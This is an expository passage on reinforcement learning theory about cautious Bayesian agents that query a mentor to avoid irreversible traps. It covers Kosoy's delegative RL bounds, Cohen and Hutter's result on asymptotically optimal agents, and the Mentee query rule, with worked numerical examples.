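# How often cautious Bayesian agents ask a mentor for help: results on query rates that fall to zero

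## Why a cautious learner asks for help, and what "less and less often" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. At each time step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward (here a number between 0 and 1) from the environment. It tries to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that starts out ignorant usually learns what its actions do by trying them. A small body of theory studies agents that can also hand any single decision to a *mentor*, either a human or a policy that the designers already trust, and learn from what the mentor does. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history so far.) For several such agents, researchers have proved that requests for help become rare. For some of these, they have also proved that the agent will probably never cause an irreparable event that the mentor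 would not have caused. Most of these agents are Bayesian, which means they hold a weighted set of hypotheses and revise the weights as evidence comes in.

### One life and no resets

Nobody resets these agents after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with an agent that has only one car. An agent with one car can fall into a *trap*, a state from which it can never recover the long-run value it has lost.

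*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. The agent has two actions, a and b, and does not know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same with a and b exchanged.

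Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is a. The agent then ruins itself at once with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The first action reveals which environment the agent is in, but only after the agent has taken the risk. *Regret*, the standard measure of the damage, is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of a benchmark, in this case that of the best policy for the environment. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and repeats that action if it yields reward has a regret of about 500 in both environments. An agent that always takes a has no regret in the first and about 1,000 in the second. Every algorithm has some value of p, so its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim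 and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version of the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most of learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the environment has no traps or that it restarts at intervals, or by measuring regret only from the agent's present position. Under that last approach, an agent that has just entered a trap has no regret from then on, because all actions in the trap are equally worthless. Kosoy remarks that algorithms with guarantees of this kind, if they cover a wide enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result about agents that eventually act optimally in every computable environment. If the true environment does not offer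 near-maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach destruction.

### What the mentor does

An agent that cannot learn safely by trying needs knowledge from somewhere else. Kosoy argues that for any task people can perform, the knowledge already exists and the difficulty is transferring it. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a specification, so a person who can answer questions is more attractive than a rulebook. In the two-environment example, one question is enough. The agent queries the mentor, who takes a, which yields a reward of 1. From then on, the agent can take a by itself.

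The protocol is nearly the same for all the agents. At each step t, the agent computes a *query probability*, θ_t, from its history of actions, observations and rewards. With probability θ_t it *queries*, meaning that the mentor chooses the action for that step; otherwise the agent follows its own policy. After a query, the agent sees which action the mentor took and what resulted. Kosoy instead treats the query as one more action the agent can take. Plaut and his co-authors let the agent see the mentor's choice before making its own, so in principle it could ignore the advice.

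All these versions assume that the mentor replies within the same time step, before the environment changes. This is acceptable for a surgeon standing beside a surgical robot. It is much less obviously acceptable for the backup driver of an autonomous car, whom Plaut and colleagues give as an example of a mentor, because a driver who needs three seconds to take in the situation may not have them. None of the versions models a mentor who is slow or unavailable. Queries also don't reduce the agent's reward. The number of queries is measured separately, and the aim is to keep both it and the regret low.

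The mentor must be trusted to avoid the disaster in question, but need not be very good at the task. Otherwise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, there would be no point in leaving the exploration to the mentor. If the task is flying, for example, the mentor should be a pilot. In a different design, the mentor would watch the agent and step in at will. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that such a mentor may fail to recognise that a long and complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the same mentor, acting alone, would never follow it. Under the query protocol, the mentor only has to act sensibly and need not judge what the agent is about to do.

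### Prior, posterior and realizability

The agent must then decide when to ask, so it needs a way to represent what it doesn't know. The Bayesian agents do this with a set of weighted hypotheses. A *world-model* is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action. A *mentor-model* is a hypothesis about the mentor's policy.

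Take an agent with just two world-models. According to the first, action a pays 1 with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise nothing; according to the second, it pays 1 with probability 0.5. Before any data the agent gives each a weight of 1/2. These starting weights are the *prior*. Now somebody takes a three times, and it pays all three times. The first world-model gave this outcome a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the second 0.5³ = 0.125. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales so that the weights sum to 1. The result, here about 0.85 and 0.15, is the *posterior*. In general, for a world-model ν and a history h,

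w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × (the product, over all past steps, of the probability ν gave to the observation and reward that occurred).

The weights of mentor-models change in the same way, except that only the steps on which the mentor acted count as evidence.

Suppose, however, that action a actually yields a reward with probability 0.9 for the first thousand steps and never again. Neither world-model describes this. Adding a third that does would help only if its prior weight were positive, because Bayes' rule multiplies weights and so can never raise one from zero. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment, and where needed the true mentor policy, is among the hypotheses with positive prior weight. All the Bayesian results depend on this assumption, and without it the posterior can only divide its weight among wrong models.

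How strong this assumption is depends on the size of the set. Kosoy works with a finite number N of hypotheses, each a joint guess about the environment and the mentor, and gives them equal prior weight. Cohen and Hutter allow any countable set, for example all the world-models that a computer program can approximate in a certain sense, and consider realizability innocuous for a set that large. But in general nobody can calculate the posterior over such a set. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) list two "tricky requirements" of the Bayesian approach, a prior that contains the truth (or something near it) and a posterior that one can compute. They observe that a finite set meets both but is unrealistic in many applications.

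### Four meanings of a vanishing query rate

A theorem that says the agent asks "less and less often" may assert any of four things.

1. The query probability θ_t tends to 0. Since θ_t depends on the history, the usual form is that this happens with probability 1, that is, in all infinite histories except a set of total probability zero.
2. The average rate tends to 0: the expected number of queries in T steps, divided by T, becomes as small as one likes when T is large enough. Computer scientists say that the number of queries is *sublinear* in T.
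3. The expected total number of queries, over an infinite life, is finite.
4. For a given horizon, meaning the stretch of future that the agent was built to care about, the number of queries stays below a stated bound, perhaps with high probability only.

Some invented schedules show how far apart the first three are.

| Query probability at step t | Tends to 0? | Average rate tends to 0? | Expected queries in the first million steps | Expected total |
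|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | yes | yes | about 1.6 | about 1.6 |
| 1/t | yes | yes | about 14 | infinite |
| 1/√t | yes | yes | about 2,000 | infinite |
| 1 if t is a perfect square, otherwise 0 | no | yes | 1,000 | infinite |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but after a trillion steps it has only reached about 28. An agent with θ_t = 1/t therefore never stops asking, though its queries become very rare. With θ_t = 1/t², the sum converges to π²/6, so the mentor can expect about 1.6 queries in total, and the first is certain. If the expected total is finite, then θ_t tends to 0 with probability 1, and so does the average rate. The converses are false. Under the 1/t schedule, θ_t tends to 0 but the expected total is infinite, and under the perfect-squares schedule, the average rate tends to 0 but θ_t does not.

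The published theorems differ in strength. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that θ_t tends to 0 with probability 1 for their agent, Mentee, and Cohen and Hutter prove the same for their pessimistic agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the *cubes* of the query probabilities is finite for their imitating agent. This is stronger than θ_t tending to 0, but it still permits infinitely many queries, as they note. For example, the schedule 1/√t satisfies this condition because its cubes add up to about 2.6.

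Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the number of queries is sublinear in T, the number of steps the agent runs. Their algorithm takes T as an input, so the result is about a family of agents, each built for a different T. It doesn't imply that any one agent asks less often near the end of its run than at the beginning. The query rate can also fall slowly as T grows. For one-dimensional inputs, their upper bound on the number of queries grows roughly as T to the power 5/6, which is 100,000 queries in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

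Kosoy's theorem is a fixed-horizon result. The horizon comes from a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of each further step into the future. An agent with γ = 0.99 cares mostly about the next hundred steps or so. For a given γ, the theorem bounds the number of queries over the agent's entire life, with high probability. But each γ requires a differently tuned agent, and the bound rises as γ approaches 1. Since any agent asks at most T times in T steps, such a bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than the horizon.

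The limit statements also don't restrict how often an agent queries in any finite stretch of time. Suppose an agent queries at every step for a billion steps, then queries with probability 1/t² at each later step t. Its query probability and average query rate both tend to 0, and its expected total number of queries is finite, but its mentor still has to answer at least a billion queries. Cohen and Hutter say that finite bounds would be ideal, but that they have only asymptotic ones. They add that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps.

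### What a falling rate is worth

An agent that always queries its mentor does exactly as well as the mentor and is exactly as safe, a result Cohen and colleagues call trivial. They object to this arrangement because the mentor's time is presumably valuable, and because an agent that always defers can never do better than its mentor, whose performance may be far from optimal.

At the other extreme, an agent that never queries has θ_t = 0 at every step and satisfies all four claims about vanishing rates. In Kosoy's pair of environments, it is the coin-tosser again and ends in the trap with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them. So a low query rate is not an achievement by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this point in their 2024 paper, where each step carries some chance of catastrophe and the agent can apply what it learns from one input to similar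 ones. They show that, without a further restriction on the mentor's policy, every algorithm with a sublinear number of queries is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case as T grows, even where the mentor is certain to avoid one. The inputs can fall into so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess there.

The agent's safety therefore depends on the steps where it does not ask, which become nearly all the steps as queries grow rarer. A risk that tends to 0 on these steps is not enough to keep it safe. If the agent has a 1/(t + 1) chance of falling into a trap at step t, given that it has survived so far, its chance of surviving T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which tends to 0. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of survival tends to one half. Survival depends on the total risk over the agent's whole life, so Plaut, Zhu and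 Russell require the total regret to vanish, not just the average per step.

The Bayesian agents differ on this point. Cohen and Hutter bound the probability that the pessimistic agent ever causes, without the mentor's involvement, an event of a specified kind that has never happened before. Mentee has no such bound. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues concede that it may generalise badly and reach a state of destruction when it acts alone.

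## Kosoy's delegative agent: a bound on the number of queries in small environments

Kosoy's agent acts in a finite *Markov decision process*. This is a world with finitely many states and actions, where the current state and the chosen action determine fixed probabilities for the next state. The agent always knows which state it is in and what reward each state gives, but it does not know the transition probabilities.

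The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each of which pairs a transition rule with a model of the mentor. The mentor's choice may depend only on the current state, so the theory does not cover mentors whose behavior changes as they tire or learn.

The pairing allows the agent to learn about a danger without encountering it. Suppose that in some of the hypotheses a certain lever is fatal, so the mentor never pulls it. If the agent sees the mentor pull the lever even once, it can rule out all of those hypotheses.

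### A mentor who is safe but need not be skilled

The *value* of a state is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from there, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. Kosoy considers the limit of this value as γ approaches 1, which gives the distant future more weight. An action is *safe* if an agent that takes it and then acts optimally still attains this limit. Wasting a thousand steps is safe because the resulting loss in value shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but stepping into a trap is unsafe. An action is *long-run optimal* if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

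Kosoy calls a mentor *ε-sane* if, in every state,

1. it takes only safe actions, and
2. there is a long-run optimal action that it takes with probability greater than ε.

The second condition is weak, since a mentor with ε = 0.05 may make no progress on 95 steps out of 100. The first is strict, since the mentor must have zero probability of taking an unsafe action. However, safety is defined by expected value, so if every available action carries a one-in-ten risk of ruin, all of them count as safe because no better action is available.

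The theorem requires ε-sanity in all N hypotheses, including the false ones, so each hypothesis must pair a world with a mentor who would be sane in that world. The mentor's behaviour is then evidence about safety, because any action the mentor might take is safe.

### The rule for asking

The algorithm has two settings, an interval length T and a weight threshold η. A hypothesis is *live* while its weight is positive.

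1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that a long-run optimal policy for the drawn hypothesis recommends. If every live hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking that action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent queries.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action.
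4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below η and rescales the rest. If this removes the drawn hypothesis, the agent spends the remainder of the interval on actions that every live hypothesis allows the mentor, and queries where there are none.

Once the agent draws its hypothesis, the query probability θ_t is always 0 or 1. The random draw, called *posterior sampling*, makes the agent try the plans that are best under each hypothesis, but only where those plans are acceptable under every hypothesis still under consideration.

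An invented example illustrates the rule. A machine with a switch starts at a slow setting that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the first hypothesis, flipping the switch moves the machine to a fast setting that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the mentor flips it with probability 1/2 at each step. Under the second, flipping the switch destroys the machine, and the mentor never flips it. Each hypothesis has prior probability 1/2, and η is 0.01.

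If the agent draws the second hypothesis, it leaves the switch alone. Under both hypotheses, the mentor might do the same, so the agent doesn't ask and learns nothing. Eventually it draws the first hypothesis, which calls for throwing the switch. Under the second hypothesis, the mentor would never throw it, so the agent asks. If the mentor throws the switch, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the agent stops asking. If the mentor leaves the switch alone, the odds of the first hypothesis halve, and the agent will ask again. After seven such answers, the first hypothesis has a weight of 1/129, which is below η, so the agent discards it and asks no more than seven times in total.

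The threshold can also make the agent discard a true hypothesis. If the first hypothesis is true, there is still a 1/128 chance that the mentor leaves the switch alone seven times in a row. The agent then rules out that hypothesis and runs the machine slowly forever, for half the reward it could have had. But without a threshold, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could keep preventing the agent from taking a useful action. Kosoy says that discarding hypotheses allows the agent to take calculated risks.

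### Why the queries run out

Every query can be expected to teach the agent something, and there is only so much to learn. Kosoy measures the agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its weights, which is ln N when they are all equal and 0 when one hypothesis holds all the weight. Consider the usual kind of query. The drawn hypothesis, with a weight of at least η, gives the mentor a chance above ε of taking the recommended action. Some other live hypothesis, also with a weight of at least η, gives the mentor no chance of taking it. Whatever the mentor does is then evidence for one against the other. Kosoy proves that a query lowers the expected entropy by at least

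η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is about 0.37ηε when ε is small. Since entropy cannot fall below 0, the expected number of queries is at most ln N divided by this amount. Russo and Van Roy had used a similar argument in 2016 to analyse posterior sampling without a mentor.

The bound can be very loose. For the machine with the switch, ε can be 0.4, so the bound is about 400 expected queries, even though the agent can never make more than seven.

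All this holds only while the true hypothesis stays live, and so does the argument for safety. The agent takes no action by itself that a live hypothesis rules out. While the true hypothesis is live, the agent therefore takes by itself only actions that the real mentor might have taken. The real mentor takes only safe actions, so the agent cannot take an unsafe one until it has discarded the true hypothesis.

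The chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), on average over the N hypotheses. This is because the agent can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses before only one is left, and each has a weight below η when it is discarded. That weight is the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that the hypothesis is true. To turn this into a proof, Kosoy compares the real world with an imaginary one in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis as soon as its weight drops below η. In the imaginary world, the agent is always safe and its expected number of queries is finite. The two worlds differ only if the signal would have been given, which leaves a residual risk of order ηN in every bound. The theory doesn't limit what the agent does after discarding the true hypothesis. It may enter a trap or keep asking, so the theorem bounds the probability of many queries, not their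 expected number.

### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Let |A| be the number of actions. Kosoy defines regret as the shortfall against the best policy for the true world, on the same 0-to-1 scale as value. The bound also depends on t̄. Each hypothesis has a maximum rate at which the value of any state changes with γ, for discount factors between the agent's own and 1, and t̄ is the average of these maximums over the hypotheses. It reflects how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, which is at most roughly t̄ steps' worth of full reward.

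Theorem 1 holds if γ is close enough to 1 for the long-run optimal actions to be optimal in every hypothesis. There is then a constant C, the same for all such problems, for which

average regret ≤ C × [ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + |A|)]

and, for every number K,

average probability of more than K queries ≤ C × [ηN + (ln N / (Kη)) × (1/ε + |A|)].

Both averages run over the N hypotheses, taking each in turn as the truth.

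The ηN term in both lines is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The t̄/T term comes from changes of plan. The agent may end an interval in a bad state for starting the next plan, and so lose up to about t̄ steps' reward once every T steps.

The square root comes from the reward the agent loses by following a false hypothesis. This loss is limited because either the rewards in an interval would be the same whichever hypothesis was true, in which case the plan was optimal anyway, or they help the agent tell the hypotheses apart.

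The last term in the regret bound covers the reward lost through the queries themselves, since the mentor may choose a poor action. The proof counts each query as losing a whole interval's reward. The term has a further factor of 1/η because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the probability of drawing it may be as low as η.

The settings pull in opposite directions. A lower η makes the loss of the truth less likely but allows more queries. A longer T means fewer changes of plan, but the agent holds on to a bad plan for longer. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Corollary 1 then gives, for each of the N hypotheses and not just on average,

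regret < C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4),

and

probability of more than K queries ≤ C × [Ξ(1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) × (N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4)].

The bound for each hypothesis is N times the bound on the average, because a single one might account for all of the average.

The agent therefore makes on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) queries over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent needs about ten times as many queries, and its normalised regret falls to a tenth. The total reward it loses still grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon.

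### What the bounds come to in numbers

With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 1, Ξ is about 98. In this environment, no recoverable mistake loses the agent more than about one step's reward. The fifth column of the table gives the value of K for which the second term of the query bound is 0.1.

| Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | η | T | Regret bound | K | Bound on the probability of more than K queries |
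|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.0098 | 20 | 0.98C | 560,000 | 1.1C |
| 10¹² | 0.00098 | 204 | 0.098C | 5.6 million | 0.2C |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.000098 | 2,041 | 0.0098C | 56 million | 0.11C |

At a horizon of a hundred million steps, the regret bound is about C. No policy can have a regret above 1, so the bound is useless unless C is small. At a trillion steps, the bound is about 0.1C, and with a probability of at least 1 − 0.2C, the agent queries on fewer than one step in 178,000. A trillion steps take about 32,000 years at one step per second, or 32 years at a thousand steps per second.

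Kosoy does not compute C, but one can bound the number of queries without it because the entropy lemma contains no hidden constant. With the settings for a trillion steps, the lemma limits the expected number of queries to about 62,000, averaged over the ten hypotheses, as long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis. For any single hypothesis, the expected number could be up to ten times higher. The chance of more than 5.6 million queries is then at most 11 percent, plus the chance of losing the true hypothesis, which for a single hypothesis is at most 10 × 9 × 0.00098, or about 9 percent. The total is about 20 percent, so C is about 1 in the half of the corollary that covers queries.

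That 9 percent is also the argument's only upper bound on the chance that the agent ever takes an unsafe action by itself in the least favourable of the ten worlds. The real risk may be far lower, but a 91 percent guarantee is poor for the uses Kosoy has in mind, such as surgery, rescue work and controlling a spaceship. The designer can improve the guarantee by lowering η, but this leads to more queries.

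The dependence on N is worse. If the agent is unsure about ten separate yes-or-no matters, such as whether each of ten switches is fatal, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. With everything else as before, bringing the regret bound back to 0.1C takes a horizon of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ steps. Kosoy had already addressed this weakness in *Entropic Regret I*, a post of August 2018. The post contrasts a bound that grows as a power of the number of hypotheses with the usual practice in reinforcement learning theory, which allows every transition rule on a fixed set of states. Kosoy planned to replace N with the entropy of the prior (only 6.9 for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses) and a measure of how complex the set of hypotheses is. As a first step, the post does this for ordinary reinforcement learning in deterministic worlds without traps.

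### Better than the mentor, but only for a chosen horizon

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so an agent with small regret can do much better than its mentor. The mentor's role is to show which actions are safe, and the agent learns from rewards which of those are good. Her example is a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of levers with unknown rewards and no traps. All actions are safe there, so even a mentor who pulls levers at random is ε-sane, provided ε is below 1/|A|. Suppose that one lever in ten gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that always asks this mentor averages 0.1 per step and has a regret of 0.9, however long it runs. Kosoy's agent never asks if it knows that the mentor picks at random. Under every hypothesis, the mentor has a positive chance of taking each action, so no action is vetoed, and the agent finds the good lever by trying them.

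The agent could not do this if the mentor never took the best action, because it would have no evidence that the action was safe and would have to avoid it. The second condition of ε-sanity rules out such a mentor. The bounds depend on ε because a mentor who rarely takes the best action takes longer to show that it is safe.

The designer must also tune the agent to one horizon, which is why Kosoy calls the algorithm "not anytime". The designer can in principle work out N, ε, |A| and t̄ from the list of hypotheses, but has to choose the horizon. In the worked example, an agent tuned for a hundred million steps has η = 0.0098 and T = 20. If it runs for a trillion steps, the terms ηN and t̄/T do not shrink, and its average regret bound stays near 0.15C, against 0.025C for an agent tuned for a trillion steps. The bound is worse if the agent tuned for a trillion steps runs for only a hundred million,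 because the last term of Theorem 1 alone comes to about 98C.

The obvious remedy is to lengthen the intervals over time. Kosoy wrote in *Dimensional regret without resets* (November 2018) that this would probably work for a related algorithm in environments without traps. The 2019 theorem does not include this change.

### Earlier versions and weaker mentors

Kosoy came to this design through a series of forum posts. The first, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), gives the agent a harder task, because only the mentor knows the reward. It allows almost any environment and a countably infinite list of hypotheses, but the mentor must be nearly rational. The mentor may choose at random, but it must strongly favour better actions, with a strength β that grows with the horizon t. A reader's comment under the post explains how fast β has to grow. The agent queries when it expects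 to lose more than a threshold by acting alone. If the threshold is t^(−1/x)/β, acting alone loses about t^((x−1)/x)/β over the whole horizon. The mentor answers at most about t^(2/x) queries, each losing about 1/β. The two totals are equal at x = 3, where both are t^(2/3)/β, so β must grow faster than t^(2/3) for the loss to vanish.

That post also discusses an objection to every version, that a human mentor does not know the true environment. Kosoy replies that no agent can do without this kind of knowledge, as the two-environment example illustrates. She proves instead that if the agent correctly assumes that the mentor's beliefs are well calibrated, it eventually does as well as anyone could, judged by those beliefs. This gives a designer who acts as the mentor a reason to build the agent, but it does not protect against the designer's own errors.

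The ε-sane mentor first appears in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (October 2017). The post lets the agent see the reward and considers only Markov decision processes, and it already obtains a regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). For a countable list of hypotheses, Kosoy proves that the regret still tends to 0, but without a rate. The post also covers *corrupt* states, where the reward signal and the mentor's advice are no longer reliable, for instance because of tampering. The same regret bound holds if the mentor never leads the agent into such a state and some near-optimal action always avoids them. Kosoy left this result out of the 2019 paper for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work.

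In a comment under the October post, Michael Cohen objects that the result seems to cover only worlds in which every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps. He points to a step in a proof that removes all states the agent cannot reach from its starting point. The objection seems to fail, because that step keeps states the agent can enter but never leave, like the ruined state in the two-environment example. The agent stays out of such states because the mentor refuses to enter them.

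Kosoy acknowledges a more serious limitation. The mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which she calls unrealistic for humans. If a disaster could strike at any moment until somebody prevents it, every step of delay loses long-run value, so a sane mentor would have to act immediately to prevent it. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, from November 2017, relaxes the condition by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones and allowing the mentor to lose long-run value at a small rate in the dangerous ones.

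Kosoy's example is a search for a code. Until someone enters the right string of n binary digits, the disaster happens at each step with a probability of order n⁻⁵. The mentor adds and deletes digits at random, and recognises the right code only when it sees the complete string. It needs about 2ⁿ steps, so for large n it almost certainly fails. The agent has N hypotheses, each with its own candidate code. It can type in a candidate and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it, and its chance of disaster falls as n^(−1/4). The agent can therefore prevent a disaster that its mentor could not, but much of its advantage comes from the list of hypotheses. Because N stays fixed as n grows, the agent has only a few codes to try instead of 2ⁿ.

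In *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments*, from the same month, Kosoy also showed a limit of this approach by constructing two hypotheses that no agent can learn if the mentor is only required to be sane. They fall outside the class of finite Markov decision processes, and after one particular action, nothing the agent does makes any difference. Requiring the mentor to also avoid small losses in the far future might fix this, but she suspected that this would demand too much. She hoped to use incomplete models instead, which describe only part of the environment and leave the rest to an arbitrary opponent. Appel and Kosoy have since proved regret bounds for models of roughly that kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

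## Mentee: an agent that asks when it expects to learn from the answer

Kosoy's bounds hold for small worlds in which the agent always knows its current state. Mentee is designed for a wider class of environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Its designers started from a negative result that Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Elliot Catt joined them as a co-author of the journal version.

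### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best attainable value with probability 1. Value is the expected discounted reward from the agent's present position onward, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in Kosoy's work.

The result requires the true environment to satisfy an assumption that Cohen and Hutter call *No Heaven*. With probability 1, the value must eventually stay below some bound less than 1, whatever the agent does (lim sup V < 1 as t → ∞). An environment that gives the full reward on every second step satisfies the assumption for a patient agent, because the value stays near one half.

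An event, such as the agent's own destruction, is *accessible infinitely often* if some situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least some fixed ε > 0. Both the plan and the test for recognising the situation must be computable. An event that is not accessible infinitely often *becomes inaccessible*. The theorem is that, under No Heaven and for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

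The proof relies on the fact that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button three times and nothing has happened. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth press, which brings maximal reward forever. If the agent never presses the button again, it cannot tell the two environments apart. But in the second environment, pressing the button would always give it a value of 1, while No Heaven keeps its actual value below 1 by a margin. The agent therefore fails to become optimal there, which contradicts the definition. The same argument applies to every later press, so the agent presses the button infinitely often. Induction extends this result to computable plans of any length.

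If each press has an independent 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 presses with probability 0.37 and 1,000 presses with probability 0.00004. Over infinitely many presses, its chance of survival is 0. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the danger becomes inaccessible, for instance because it can no longer reach the button. Cohen and Hutter call an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction "incapacitated". A similar theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over their lifetime. Neither theorem gives a time by which the disaster must happen.

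One of the two authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Much depends on requiring optimality in *every* computable environment, including those whose laws change tomorrow. Readers questioned this requirement under Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*. One argued that people know the laws of physics will hold, so they can do well without exploring exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that under more realistic uncertainty they must either forgo some knowledge or be destroyed. Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not simply to maximise expected reward under a prior, since such an agent may decide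 that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen answered that the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the prior, and almost every policy is optimal under some prior, so little can be said in general about how much it will explore or learn. Rohin Shah thought that some exploration is safe without a mentor. For example, he tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but he is confident that they won't kill him.

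Shah's example requires a good model of what is poisonous, which an agent that starts out ignorant doesn't have. Cohen advises having a person or some other trusted entity do the exploring for such an agent.

### The query rule

Mentee starts with a prior over all computable world-models and a separate prior over mentor-models. When it acts by itself, it follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all its world-models by posterior weight. The probability that it queries the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn from the answer.

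The measure of learning is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between its beliefs after some stretch of time, w′, and its beliefs before, w:

KL(w′ ‖ w) = Σ w′(ν, π) × ln [w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a world-model ν and a mentor-model π. This *information gain* is 0 if the beliefs have not changed. Let V_m(t) be the gain that Mentee expects, at step t, from handing the next m steps to the mentor. To work it out, Mentee averages over everything its current beliefs predict that the mentor might do and that the world might do in response.

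In the earlier pair of world-models, action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.5. If Mentee already knows that the mentor always takes a, and gives the two models equal weight, the expected information gain from one step is about 0.10. After three rewards in a row, the expected gain from another step falls to 0.058.

In the journal version, the query probability is

θ_t = Σ_{m ≥ 1} Σ_{k = 0}^{m − 1} [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) × V_m(t − k)},

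leaving out terms that refer to times before the start. The designer chooses the constant η > 0, and a larger η makes Mentee ask more.

The sum over m accounts for lessons that take several steps. If the mentor has to walk nine steps to reach something worth seeing on the tenth, V₁ may be close to 0 while V₁₀ is large. The sum over k keeps a promising lesson raising the query probability until its m steps are over. Mentee decides afresh at each step whether to query, so without this sum it might stop querying halfway through the lesson. The fractions in front add up to 1, so θ_t never exceeds 1. One-step lessons can contribute at most 1/2, two-step lessons at most 1/6, and all lessons longer than ten steps together at most 1/11.

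*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had used a very similar schedule for Inq, an agent that explores by itself. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about the cat applies to it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) added a mentor to the rule. Its agent is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the current episode, and it hands whole episodes to a human with probability min{1, η × expected information gain}.

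### Why there is only so much to learn

Both of Mentee's priors must have finite entropy, Σ w ln(1/w). This is possible even with infinitely many hypotheses. If the nth hypothesis has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the entropy is about 1.39. If the weights fall off as slowly as 1/(n(ln n)²), the entropy is infinite, even though the weights have a finite sum. For Inq, Cohen and colleagues make the weight of a world-model proportional to 2^(−(1 + ε)K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the model and ε is a small positive number included to keep the entropy finite.

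The entropy limits how much Mentee can expect to learn in its whole life. If a hypothesis is true, the information Mentee gains about it over each stretch is the increase in the logarithm of its weight. Over successive stretches, these increases add up to the logarithm of the final weight minus the logarithm of the initial weight w. No weight can exceed 1, so the total is at most ln(1/w), and averaging this bound over the prior gives the entropy. In the example with two world-models, the expected gains from all future steps add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

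To turn this into a statement about queries, let ρ be the amount that an m-step lesson starting now contributes to θ_t.

1. The contribution stays in the query probability for m steps, so the mentor acts on all of them with probability at least ρ^m.
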